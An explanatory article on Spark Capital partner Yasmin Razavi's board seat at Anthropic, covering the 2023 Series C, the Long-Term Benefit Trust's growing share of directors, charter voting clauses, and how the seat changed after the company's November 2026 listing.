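# Yasmin Razavi's seat on Anthropic's board of directors

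## How did a Spark Capital partner come to sit on Anthropic's board?

Yasmin Razavi is a general partner at Spark Capital, an American venture capital firm, and a director of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the AI assistant Claude. She joined the board in May 2023, when Spark led a $450 million investment in the company, and she holds the one seat that investors fill. Forbes' *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026) described her in May 2026 as the only Anthropic investor with a board seat. She still held that position after the company listed on the stock market in November 2026, according to Ciobanu's *Povestea de succes a lui Yasmin Razavi, tânăra născută în Iran* (2026).

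### Boards, preferred stock and public benefit

In the post that introduced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic describes how a corporate board usually works. The board chooses and supervises the company's leadership, especially the chief executive, and the leadership hires and manages everyone else. Stockholders elect the directors, can remove them, and are the only people who can sue them for failing in their duties. Companies also often pay directors in shares. These arrangements push directors toward the financial interests of stockholders, and Anthropic's case for an unusual board starts from that observation.

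Start-ups raise money in rounds, named Series A, Series B and so on. One firm usually leads a round by negotiating the price and terms on which other investors then buy. A lead investor often asks for a board seat because it may hold its shares for years without being able to sell them easily, and a seat brings regular information and a vote on who runs the company. In an overview of its business, Spark Capital (2026) reports that its early-stage venture fund "almost always" takes a board seat. The overview doesn't say the same of the larger growth investments that Razavi makes, so her seat at Anthropic was perhaps less routine than it looks.

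Venture investors normally buy preferred stock, a class of shares with rights that common stock (the kind founders and employees hold) lacks. Preferred holders typically get their money back first if the company sells for a low price, and they vote as a separate group on certain questions. A company writes these rights into its certificate of incorporation, or charter, which Anthropic files with the state of Delaware. The separate vote makes an investor seat possible. If a charter reserves one director for preferred holders to elect, common holders cannot outvote them on that choice, however many shares they own.

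Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a form that Delaware law offers to businesses with a declared social purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its listing, directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This duty binds every director, including one elected by investors, but directors aren't told how much weight to give each interest. The duty is also hard to enforce. Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, told TIME that the structure gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to sue over it.

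Anthropic itself added the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees elect and remove directors through Class T stock, special shares that only the Trust holds. Anthropic created these shares and the investor seat at the same time, in the financing that brought Razavi in.

### Anthropic in early 2023

Seven people left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, including the siblings Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. ChainCatcher's *AI startup Anthropic completes $450 million Series C funding* (2023) reports a $124 million Series A in 2021 and a $580 million Series B in 2022 led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Google then invested about $400 million for a stake of roughly 10%. These sums add up to the $1.1 billion that Axios (2023) gives as Anthropic's total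 before the Spark deal. SiliconANGLE's *Generative AI startup Anthropic raises another $300M, bringing its value to $4.1B* (2023) put Google's investment at $300 million, but the sums reach $1.1 billion only with the larger figure.

The money had paid for an early version of Claude but would not pay for much more. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft had then invested $10 billion in OpenAI. Anthropic was widely seen as OpenAI's main competitor, but it had very little revenue and no product on general sale. Flippin (2023), in *Friday Funding*, noted on March 10 that Claude was still in closed beta. It launched later that month, according to GIC's *Anthropic raises 13B Series F at 183B post money valuation* (2025).

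TechCrunch obtained the pitch deck for Anthropic's Series C, and Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* carried extracts. Anthropic planned to build a model, tentatively called "Claude-Next", that would be ten times more capable than the best AI of the day, and expected to spend $1 billion on it over 18 months. It wanted to raise as much as $5 billion within two years. Investors who bought shares in early 2023 could therefore expect far larger rounds to reduce their percentage ownership before anyone knew whether the product would sell.

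Most traditional venture firms stayed away because they feared spending billions on an also-ran, according to Forbes. That account dates from 2026 and relies on the recollections of Razavi and Daniela Amodei, both of whom it portrays favorably. The Information, which broke the news of the deal on March 8, 2023, described Anthropic's valuation as a sign of the "recent fervor" of venture capitalists for generative AI. Both accounts can be true, since investors may have been eager to fund generative AI but wary of Anthropic. *Anthropic Report* (2024), from Notice.co, a vendor that says it takes its share data from corporate filings, lists the same price per share, $11.2261, for the Series B of April 2022 and the Series C of 2023. If the figure is right, Spark paid no more per share after ChatGPT's success than Bankman-Fried's group had paid before it, which would support the Forbes account of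 wariness.

### Spark's decision

Spark Capital was founded in 2005 and, by its own count, had 14 investors and $8.7 billion of committed capital in early 2026. It runs early-stage funds and growth funds. The growth funds put $25 million to $100 million into each of 20 to 25 companies, mostly at Series B or C. Razavi joined the growth team in July 2017 after working at the consultancy McKinsey, the venture firm Index Ventures and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, where she was a product manager (FinSMEs, 2017). According to the firm's profile of her, Spark Capital's *Yasmin Razavi*, she favors highly technical founders and invests once a company has reached "product-market fit", meaning that customers plainly want its product. Anthropic met the first criterion but did not yet have the customers to meet the second.

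Razavi wrote two long investment memos to persuade her partners. She told Forbes that the check was the largest in Spark's history and described the decision as "a big leap of faith, but this was the team that built GPT-3", OpenAI's 2020 language model. She publicly justified the investment by the team's earlier work, and hardly at all by anything Anthropic had sold.

The headline of the Forbes profile puts Spark's investment at $75 million and its later value at $3 billion. Spark led the $450 million round by setting the terms, but contributed only a sixth of the money. The Currency calls the investment relatively late by the traditional standards of venture capital, since it came in the third round, two years after the founding. The Information, in a March 2026 report on Spark's fundraising, calls Spark the first venture firm to back Anthropic. The two descriptions are compatible because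 much of the earlier money came from rich individuals and Google.

### The round and its price

The $300 million raise first reported in March 2023 and the $450 million Series C that Anthropic announced on May 23 were probably the same round, though some outlets treated them as separate. Notice.co's data show two blocks of Series C stock, worth about $296 million and $150 million at the same share price, and give March 30 as the closing date.

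Anthropic named Google, Salesforce Ventures, Sound Ventures, Zoom Ventures "and others" as participants alongside Spark. *Spark Capital Leads Anthropic $450M Series C*, a notice from Spark's law firm, Gunderson Dettmer, also lists Menlo Ventures.

Anthropic's announcement gave no valuation, and the published figures differ. The Information reported $4.1 billion before the new investment, citing two people familiar with the matter. Forbes wrote $5 billion three years later. Adding the whole $450 million investment to The Information's figure closes much of the gap, giving $4.55 billion. That is close to the $4.6 billion PitchBook figure cited in Fast Company Middle East's *Anthropic pulls in another $450 million to build safe AI*. Axios and others made the difference look larger by repeating the $4.1 billion without the word "pre-investment". The $5 billion may be a generous rounding, or it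 may echo Anthropic's asking price. ChainCatcher's *The artificial intelligence company Anthropic, which was led by SBF* says the company had told some potential investors that it hoped for at least that much. The Information is the stronger source because its report dates from the deal itself, describes its sourcing and specifies the kind of valuation. The best reading is therefore about $4.1 billion before the investment and a little over $4.5 billion after it.

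In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that Razavi had joined its board "in connection with the Series C round". It quoted her praising the company's "world-class technical team" and saying, "I am delighted to join their Board." Anthropic also said it had spent the past year refining its governance, thanked its investors for supporting this, and promised details within months.

### One amendment, two new powers

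Anthropic explained in its post on the Trust that it had amended its charter at the close of the Series C to create the Class T stock and, "at the same time", a new director seat for the Series C and later investors to fill. If Notice.co has the closing date right, the seat existed for almost two months before the public heard of Razavi's appointment.

Neither the announcement nor the post states outright that Razavi fills this seat, but the timing makes it close to certain. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a later reading of the charter by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), supports this by identifying her as the director whom holders of voting preferred stock elect.

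Anthropic said the investor seat would keep investors' views "directly represented on the board into the future". The same amendment started a process by which the Trust would come to elect most of the directors, so without a reserved seat, investors could have ended up with no director of their own. The order of events makes it natural to guess that investors got the seat in return for accepting the Trust, though Anthropic did not describe it that way. A forerunner of the Trust, the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", was already in the Series A investment documents of 2021. The committee was not due to elect its first director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time before then to rework the legal structure and look for trustees. By Anthropic's account, the investor seat was new with the Series C.

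Anthropic justified the Class T stock by pointing to externalities, the costs and benefits that a transaction imposes on people who never agreed to it, such as pollution from a factory. Customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate terms with a company, but the general public has no contract to negotiate. Anthropic expected AI to produce externalities on an unprecedented scale, including national security risks, economic disruption and great gains in health, and the law had not caught up. Public benefit status allowed Anthropic's directors to consider the public but did not make them accountable to anyone for doing so. The Trust, "a different kind of stockholder", was meant to provide that accountability. Anthropic expected it to focus on rare, high-stakes choices, such as whether the leadership tests a future model carefully for catastrophic risks or hurries to be first to market, rather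 than on ordinary commercial strategy.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the arrangement for Anthropic, describes it as a "purpose trust". The trustees manage it to further a purpose that mirrors the company's own, and it has no beneficiaries. The Class T shares carried only a tiny financial claim at first, and by the 2026 filing they carried none. They carry votes for directors, at first for one of five and later for a majority, and a right to advance notice of certain major corporate actions. The trustees may also request company information, within limits.

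Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. They included Jason Matheny, head of the policy research institute RAND Corporation, and Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. The investors' director is therefore consulted about new trustees but cannot vote on them.

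Investors also kept some protection outside the board. Morley and colleagues write that groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough can go to court to enforce the Trust's terms. A sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority rises as the Trust's power grows. Anthropic calls this a "failsafe" for a structure it regards as an experiment. The size of the required supermajority is harder to establish. loops found no such override in the charter as of October 2026 and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

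## Who else has sat on the board, and how has its balance changed?

The board Razavi joined had five seats, according to Morley and colleagues, but until May 2024 only four directors were publicly known: Razavi, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. The Trust had the right to fill one seat and had not announced a choice. Four more directors have joined since then, and two people have left.

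| Director | Main role | Elected by | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Common stockholders | Before May 2024 | – |
| Daniela Amodei | President of Anthropic | Common stockholders, probably | Before May 2024 | – |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Open Philanthropy | Unclear | Before May 2024 | May 2024 |
| Yasmin Razavi | General partner, Spark Capital | Series C and later investors | May 2023 | – |
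| Jay Kreps | Chief executive of Confluent | The Trust | May 2024 | May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The Trust | May 2025 | – |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft | The Trust, probably | February 2026 | – |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | The Trust | April 2026 | – |

### Muehlhauser leaves and Kreps arrives

In late May 2024 Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Jay Kreps, co-founder of the data infrastructure company Confluent. Kreps was the Trust's first publicly announced choice. The same post said that Muehlhauser had "separately" decided to step down and focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. Daniela Amodei thanked him for helping Anthropic through its "first phase of growth in line with our public benefit mission". The board still had four members and one empty seat.

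Anthropic did not say which seat Kreps took. He probably filled the Trust's original seat, but he may have replaced Muehlhauser directly. The Trust already had a seat to fill, and outside readers of the charter read it to mean that the Trust would elect a fifth director first and take over the seats of Muehlhauser and Daniela Amodei later. If Kreps filled the original seat, Muehlhauser's stayed empty for a year, until the Trust chose Reed Hastings in May 2025, though no announcement links Hastings to that seat.

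Hastings had stepped down as co-chief executive of Netflix in 2023. A report in The Verge, reposted as *Netflix co founder reed hastings anthropic board of directors*, named the Amodeis, Razavi and Kreps as his fellow directors. That made five, and every seat had a known occupant for the first time since Razavi joined. Pasricha's organization chart in *Anthropic*, published by The Information in November 2025, listed the same five. The Trust had publicly appointed two of them.

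### The schedule for a Trust majority

Two of five directors was fewer than the Trust was entitled to elect by then. According to Morley and colleagues, the Trust was to elect one of the five directors, then two, then three, with each increase coming after a set time or once Anthropic had raised a set amount of money.

Under the charter, the Trust would gain its third and final seat on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total, whichever came first. TIME reported in May 2024 that the Trust elected one director at the time, and that the number would rise to two in July and three in November. The November date suggests the board made its determination around March 2024, eight months earlier. Anthropic's fundraising had therefore brought the Trust's majority forward by about two and a half years.

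Both dates passed without a new director. Hastings arrived ten months after the Trust was due its second seat, and Anthropic did not announce a majority of Trust-appointed directors until April 2026, 17 months after the Trust was due its third. This didn't necessarily breach the schedule, because the milestones determined when the trustees could elect more directors, and they could also leave a seat empty or keep the person already in it.

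In 2024, before the delay was visible, critics who follow the governance of AI companies asked what the milestones were and whether the Trust had appointed Kreps on schedule. They also pointed out that the Trust was short of trustees. Jason Matheny had left in December 2023 and Paul Christiano in April 2024, leaving three of the original five. Critics regarded the two who left as the Trust's AI safety experts.

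The dates in TIME settled the question about milestones, and at least one of the critics found them reassuring. The reason the Trust was slow to use its new seats remained unclear, and Anthropic gave none when it announced the majority. The shortage of trustees may have contributed. A less troubling explanation is that the seat the Trust acquired in November 2024 was Daniela Amodei's and the trustees left her in it, as some outside readers of the charter believe. If so, the Trust had the power to choose a majority on time but did not use all of it.

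According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the Trust has held the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. Outdated official language has added to the confusion about this. In October 2026, Kahn (2026) wrote in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the Trust could elect "a growing share" of a seven-person board "and eventually a majority", which closely follows the wording of Anthropic's 2023 post, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

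### How the Trust reached four of seven

The board grew quickly in early 2026. Chris Liddell joined on February 13. He had been chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, and deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026), published the day he joined, highlighted his key role in taking General Motors public. That experience was relevant to Anthropic, which filed a confidential draft for its own listing in June. Anthropic did not say who had elected him, noting in its announcement only that stockholders and the Trust elect the board between them.

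Vas Narasimhan, a physician who runs the drug company Novartis, followed on April 14. This time Anthropic said that the Trust had made the appointment and that Trust-appointed directors "now make up a majority of the Board". It listed seven directors, so the Trust had appointed at least four of them.

Of the seven directors, only Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan were clearly the Trust's choices. Razavi held the investor seat and Dario Amodei held a seat elected by common stockholders, so the fourth Trust-appointed director had to be either Liddell or Daniela Amodei. The Trust could not have appointed both, because it would then have had four of the six directors before Narasimhan joined, and his appointment would not have created the majority.

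loops settles on Liddell by elimination. In that reading of the charter, common stockholders elect two directors, holders of voting preferred stock elect one and the Trust elects four. If the Amodeis hold the two common seats and Razavi the preferred one, Liddell must be in a Trust seat. The weak point is the placing of Daniela Amodei. If the trustees had kept her in a seat they controlled, Anthropic might have counted her as the fourth, and Liddell would be a stockholders' director. That would also explain why his announcement did not credit the Trust.

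Liddell is still the more likely Trust appointee. "Trust-appointed" would be a strange description of a co-founder who was on the board before the Trust had appointed anyone. The timing also fits, because the board had five members in November 2025 and, by Zinner's account, the Trust gained its right to four of seven seats in February, the month Liddell joined. The larger board would have had room for Daniela Amodei in a second common seat and for two new directors in Trust seats. Anthropic could settle the question by saying who elected Liddell.

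It is harder to judge how freely the trustees chose these people. loops infers from the charter that the Trust is a party to a "Voting Agreement", and thinks it might oblige the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Stockholders of private companies commonly sign such contracts, which often specify who gets which seat. This one was not public in early October 2026, so outsiders could not tell whether it limited the trustees at all.

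All four of the Trust's likely choices built their careers as senior executives, and none is an AI safety researcher. The trustees come from a different mix of fields, and Anthropic describes the Trust in its S-1 as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. After Kreps's appointment, some critics worried that the Trust was passing over safety specialists, and one regretted that nobody with that focus had replaced Muehlhauser.

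Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust, described its task differently when Narasimhan joined, saying he wanted directors who would ensure that Anthropic "responsibly balances its commitment to stockholders and its public benefit mission". An experienced chief executive can meet that standard, and Shah pointed to Narasimhan's record of "stewarding breakthrough science responsibly". The critics' worry is reasonable, but a director's career is weak evidence of how he would vote if safety and revenue conflicted.

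### Kreps resigns

The majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps stepped down on May 22, 2026, which he announced on LinkedIn. An organization chart that The Information last updated on May 18 still listed him among seven directors, which fits that date. But the chart is only a rough guide, because it also listed Matheny and Christiano as members of the Trust about two years after they had left.

loops attributes the resignation to a conflict of interest, but with the word "presumably" and without naming the conflict. That is a guess about Kreps's motives, and it should not be repeated as his own explanation.

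Kreps's departure left six directors, of whom the Trust had appointed Hastings, Narasimhan and probably Liddell. The Trust's appointees had gone from a majority to exactly half, although it kept its right to elect four. Anthropic's S-1 of October 26 said the directors elected through the Class T stock would together form "a majority of the authorized members" of the board. This was accurate despite the vacancy, because authorized members are the seats that exist, whether or not anyone occupies them. But until the trustees replaced Kreps, their appointees could not outvote the other directors, so the Trust had less practical influence than the phrase suggests.

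The Trust also had vacancies during these months. Kahn reports that the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke became a trustee in July, and that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. That left three trustees for five positions: Shah, Bernanke and Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a research institute. The astrophysicist Chris Stubbs became the fourth in October. By then Shah was the only one of the five original trustees still serving. Neither Kahn nor loops reports a reason for the wait, but the Trust may have found it hard to recruit a director while it was two members short and preparing for a stock market listing.

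Kreps's seat was still empty on October 7, when loops listed the board and wrote that the Trust "should really get on filling that vacant seat". The entries in Anthropic's *Announcements* for October 28 to November 10 do not include a new director. On November 21, two days after Anthropic listed its shares, Zinner cited the final prospectus and again gave the Trust four of seven seats, but that count doesn't show whether the vacant seat had been filled.

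It is therefore unclear whether the Trust replaced Kreps before the listing. The latest date for which every board member can be confirmed is October 7, when the board consisted of Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei (chair), Razavi, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan.

### Razavi's place on a larger board

Razavi is now the longest-serving director apart from the two founders. Muehlhauser and Kreps have both left, and Hastings, the next longest-serving, joined two years after her. She is also still the only director from an outside investor, although Spark is far from the largest. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4% after the listing. Neither company has an executive on the board, and both hold a class of stock that carries no vote on general matters.

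Even so, Razavi's share of the board's votes has shrunk. In early 2024 she was one of four known directors, and the Trust had appointed none of the others. After Kreps replaced Muehlhauser, Razavi and the Amodeis still held three of the four seats, so any two of them could block a decision that needed a majority, and all three could pass one. By April 2026 they held only three of seven seats. Kreps's resignation brought them back to half, and they will be a minority again once the Trust fills his seat.

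## What can the investor seat do that other seats cannot?

On most questions, Razavi's seat gives her no more power than any other director. Anthropic's charter gives each director one vote on every board matter. All directors also have the same public benefit duty, so Razavi cannot treat Spark's return as her only concern.

The seat has nonetheless had some powers that the others lacked, under charter clauses that gave special effect to one director's approval. Anthropic changed those clauses at least twice between 2023 and the listing.

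### The 61% clause

The March 2025 charter refers to an "Electing Preferred Director", the director elected by holders of voting preferred stock. loops notes that the formal definition is in a voting agreement that was not public, but thinks it reasonable to assume the term means the preferred holders' appointee, who is Razavi.

The charter allowed an exception to the ordinary voting rule for the Electing Preferred Director. On matters listed in the Investors' Rights Agreement, a contract between Anthropic and its investors, the board might need approval from either that director or at least 61% of the directors then serving. The September 2023 charter had no such clause, so Anthropic added it after Razavi joined. It applied only while preferred holders had the right to elect a director.

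The clause seems to add a condition on top of a majority vote. Razavi could not approve a listed matter alone or block one that enough other directors supported. The number needed depended on the size of the board. The counts below come from applying the 61% rule to each board size, and Anthropic has not published them.

| Directors serving | Period | Ordinary majority | Votes needed if Razavi refused |
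|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | March 2025 | 3 | All 3 others |
| 5 | May 2025 to February 2026 | 3 | All 4 others |
| 6 | February to April 2026, and from late May 2026 | 4 | 4 of the 5 others |
| 7 | April 14 to May 22, 2026 | 4 | 5 of the 6 others |

Trust-appointed directors would have held three of five seats (60%) or four of seven (57%). On either board, they could have passed ordinary business alone but not a listed matter, which had a 61% threshold. That figure looks deliberate, because three of five directors would have met a 60% threshold. Still, the Trust's appointees would not have needed Razavi's vote in particular. One more vote from any other director would have brought them to 80% of a five-member board or 71% of a seven-member one.

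When the number of directors was even, however, any ordinary majority already met the threshold, with or without Razavi, because three of four is 75% and four of six is 67%. But the same charter gave the chief executive a second vote to break ties, and that vote could not satisfy the clause. If Razavi and one colleague had opposed a listed matter in March 2025, when four directors were serving, Dario Amodei could have broken the tie, but his side would still have had only two of four directors, or three of five votes (60%) if his extra vote counted. The Trust had appointed only one director at that point, so the clause limited the chief executive more than the Trust.

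### Could the clause have protected the chief executive?

Drake Thomas, who has worked at Anthropic since 2024 according to his profile on the forum LessWrong, bought the March 2025 charter from the state of Delaware and put it online. He read the clause to mean that three Trust-appointed directors on a board of five could not take certain actions by themselves, plausibly including dismissing the chief executive. He found this somewhat concerning and lowered his estimate of the Trust's formal power, though only moderately.

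Thomas cautioned that his conclusion depended on an Investors' Rights Agreement he could not access, that the charter was hard to interpret without training in corporate law, and that he might have missed important considerations. He was less worried about the trustees' formal powers than about whether they had enough AI safety expertise and were engaged enough.

If removing the chief executive, Dario Amodei, was on the list, Razavi would have had something close to a veto over it, although the charter did not give her one. Trust-appointed directors who wanted to dismiss him would have needed one more vote. The only other directors outside the Trust's control were Amodei himself and his sister, so Razavi would have been the obvious person to ask.

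But this is conjecture, because the list was not public. The charter said only that the special approval "may be required" and left the circumstances to be set out in the agreement. The list could have covered only investors' financial concerns, such as borrowing or dealings with insiders. If so, the clause would not have affected who ran the company.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed an investors' rights agreement among the 33 exhibits to its S-1 in October 2026. It is unconfirmed whether that version lists matters needing special approval. Even if it does, Anthropic may have revised the agreement since March 2025, so the filed text may not show what the clause covered then.

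The clause also had little time to restrain a Trust majority, because Trust-appointed directors outnumbered the others for only 38 days in the spring of 2026 and the clause was gone by September. Nothing public suggests that the board ever used it.

### What the September 2026 charter changed

Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026 as it prepared to go public. According to loops' October 7 description, the new version no longer contains the 61% clause, and the Electing Preferred Director's only remaining special power concerns anti-dilution protection.

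Dilution is the fall in an investor's percentage ownership when a company issues new shares. Preferred stock usually converts into common stock at a fixed rate, and an anti-dilution provision improves that rate if the company issues new shares too cheaply. An investor whose preferred share would have become one common share might receive 1.05 instead, which further dilutes everyone without the same protection. Charters often exempt routine share issues, such as shares for employees, because a company that pays its staff in stock would otherwise trigger the provision repeatedly.

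According to loops, an investor protection at Anthropic takes effect for certain kinds of share issue, such as a new employee option plan, if the Electing Preferred Director does not approve. If Razavi refused, the board could still create the plan by a simple majority, but it would be more costly for common stockholders, including the founders and employees. This protection is fairly ordinary and much narrower than a say over unspecified matters in a private contract.

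The Investors' Rights Agreement might have given her more powers. It "probably" grants the Electing Preferred Director some, according to loops, who had not seen it. This is somewhat less likely since the clause was deleted from the charter, because the charter no longer provides for the special board vote that the agreement could previously have used.

The chief executive still has a tie-breaking vote after the amendment, but only while he is also a director, and not on questions where he has a conflict of interest. His own dismissal would presumably be such a question, so he could not break a tie on it, although a tied motion would fail anyway.

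By then, the board could tie. Jay Kreps's resignation had left six directors, three of them probably chosen by the Trust, and the Chinese news site Ifeng, citing TechCrunch, still counted one vacancy in late October. If the Trust's three appointees had voted one way and the Amodeis and Razavi the other, Dario Amodei's second vote would have broken the tie in his favor. If Razavi had instead joined the Trust's appointees, they would have won four to two. Her ordinary vote could therefore settle any dispute between the founders and the Trust's appointees, which probably gave her more influence than the special power that remained in the charter.

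### The investors' votes as stockholders

Preferred holders also had a possible check on the Trust that did not depend on Razavi. Anthropic has said since 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust without its trustees' consent. The March 2025 charter set the threshold at either 85% of the voting stock or a combination of 75% of the founders' shares, 50% of the Series A preferred stock and 75% of the remaining voting preferred stock.

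Spark's Series C shares fell into the last group. Holders of just over a quarter of the shares in that group could have blocked the second route, and holders of just over 15% of all voting stock could have blocked the first. Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so they counted in neither calculation. Venture investors therefore had more say over the Trust's future than you would expect from their share of the company's total value.

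The 2024 post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, from the blog AI Lab Watch, reports that changing the charter's provisions on the Trust also required the approval of at least 75% of the board, so meeting the threshold may not have been enough. On a board of five, six or seven, any two directors could have blocked such a change. Razavi could have done so with one ally, but so could any other director, and the Trust's appointees could have done so on their own once there were two of them.

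The post also identifies an apparent contradiction in the charter. One article set out how stockholders could approve changes to the Trust, while another seemed to keep the Class T stock in existence until the Trust agreed to convert it. The post calls this reading "crazy" and says it may be a misunderstanding of the document.

loops reached a similar view of the September 2026 charter. It lets stockholders convert the Class T stock into ordinary common stock, but only with the Trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes. On this reading, the thresholds in the charter were never a way to overrule unwilling trustees, which is why loops looks to the trust agreement for the override. Rijo lists that agreement among the S-1 exhibits, but the size of the supermajority it requires, and whether former preferred holders still count separately, are unconfirmed.

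### After the listing

The investor seat appears to have ended as a separate legal category when Anthropic went public, although Razavi stayed on the board. The seat depended on a separate vote by holders of preferred stock. Companies normally convert preferred stock into common stock when they go public, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a voting structure consisting entirely of common stock.

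Anthropic has five classes of stock. The public buys Class A, which carries one vote per share. Class N has the same economic rights but generally no vote, and strategic partners such as Amazon and Google hold most of it. Employees other than the founders receive Class E, which carries a vote only on limited matters. The Trust elects and removes its directors through Class T. Class F is a single share held by a company that the seven co-founders own. It carries 50.1% of the vote on matters put to stockholders generally.

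Those matters include electing every director the Trust does not choose. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the Trust and the founders' company can together elect the whole board. A director elected by former preferred holders alone would not fit that arrangement. The seat's original basis therefore almost certainly ended when the offering closed on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026), because the company was due to issue the Class F share immediately before the closing. The anti-dilution power would also have ended if all the preferred stock converted.

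Spark's preferred shares likely became Class A stock, as an ordinary financial investor's would, but this is unconfirmed. It is also unconfirmed whether any contract still promises Spark a board seat. The S-1 exhibits include a stockholders' agreement, and such agreements sometimes require large holders to support a particular candidate. The final prospectus and the charter that took effect at the listing should settle both questions.

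A director can stay in office after the class that elected her no longer exists, so Razavi's continued presence on the board does not show that investors kept the seat.

### Who will choose Razavi's successor?

In practice, the founders will probably choose the next person to hold Razavi's seat. The Trust fills four board seats and the general vote fills the other three, which the Amodeis and Razavi presumably hold. If all the Class A holders backed one candidate and the founders' company backed another, the founders' candidate would win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Issuing more shares to the public cannot dilute the founders' vote.

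According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), when most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. If Class A holders split 60 to 40 in favor of a candidate, the Class F votes do too, so the public in effect decides. Spark could then influence the result, but only as one Class A holder among many.

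The founders also have a say in nominations. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the Trust's power to elect most of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. A controlled company does not need a fully independent nominating committee, and Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its committee. The founders could choose another venture investor to succeed Razavi, but there is no sign that they have to.

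The end of her term is less clear. KSL reports that the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms only after the Class F share is gone. That suggests annual elections until then, in which case Razavi would face her first vote under the new system at the 2027 annual meeting. Neither the date of that meeting nor the length of her current term is confirmed. The founders could presumably remove her sooner, since stockholders who can elect a director can usually dismiss one. If she resigned between meetings, the other directors might fill the vacancy, as boards commonly do, but the rule in Anthropic's new charter is also unconfirmed.

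Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will "largely run Anthropic indefinitely" through Class F and can overrule the Trust if employees support them. The voting rules don't fully support the first claim, because the Trust can still choose four directors and the founders cannot outvote a united majority of the board. Employees do have a check on the Trust. Ifeng reports that when the Trust nominates one "designated" director among its four, or removes that person without cause, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the decision to an employee vote. Razavi's seat appears to have no such procedure.

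The founders' control of her seat could eventually end. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have been at the company for 90 days in a row. Class A holders would then elect the directors whom the Trust does not choose, and outside investors would regain real influence over those seats. They would vote as ordinary Class A holders, without the reserved board seat that the Series C investors obtained in 2023.

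## What is publicly known of Razavi's work and interests as a director?

Razavi has explained publicly why she invested in Anthropic but has said much less about what she does on its board. Most of the evidence about her role is indirect and comes from the value of Spark's stake, her other investments and the kinds of decisions that reach the board.

### Her public statements

Razavi made her fullest known comment on Anthropic's safety work in May 2023, when Anthropic announced its Series C. She said Spark was excited to partner with the company on its "mission to build reliable and honest AI systems", and described the staff as "dedicated to building safe and capable AI systems". She also saw the response to Anthropic's products as a hint that AI could unlock "a new paradigm of flourishing in our society".

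She was speaking mainly as an investor, on behalf of "all of us at Spark". Only her closing line was about joining the board, and she didn't say there how she understood the job. She mentioned safety and capability together, as things the team would deliver, but didn't discuss what the company should do if they conflicted. A funding announcement is an unlikely place to discuss that, so the omission is weak evidence of her views.

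Forbes profiled her in May 2026, when she first appeared on its Midas List of the top 100 venture investors. She told the magazine that the investment "wasn't one of these spray-and-pray moments where you get lucky", meaning backing many start-ups in the hope that one succeeds. A Wall Street Journal article from July 2026, republished by The Currency, opens with her "unusual position" as the only outside investor on the board, then describes her as one of a new generation changing venture capital as companies stay private longer. Both articles treat the board seat as a sign of her success as an investor.

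### Committees, independence, pay and shares

A US prospectus must describe each director's recent career, pay and shareholding, and identify the directors whom the board considers independent. Razavi's career is well documented. Spark Capital says she studied engineering at the University of Toronto, earned an MBA at Harvard, and worked at Snap on the technology behind the app's revenue. Her committee posts, pay and shareholding are unconfirmed, as is whether the board considers her independent.

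Spark's investment would not by itself prevent the board from calling Razavi independent, because Nasdaq's test concerns employment and other ties to management and does not disqualify a director for share ownership alone. Nasdaq also requires an audit committee of at least three independent directors, although a newly listed company has up to a year to complete it. Only four of the directors known in October 2026 were not founders, which makes Razavi an obvious candidate for the committee but isn't evidence that she serves on it.

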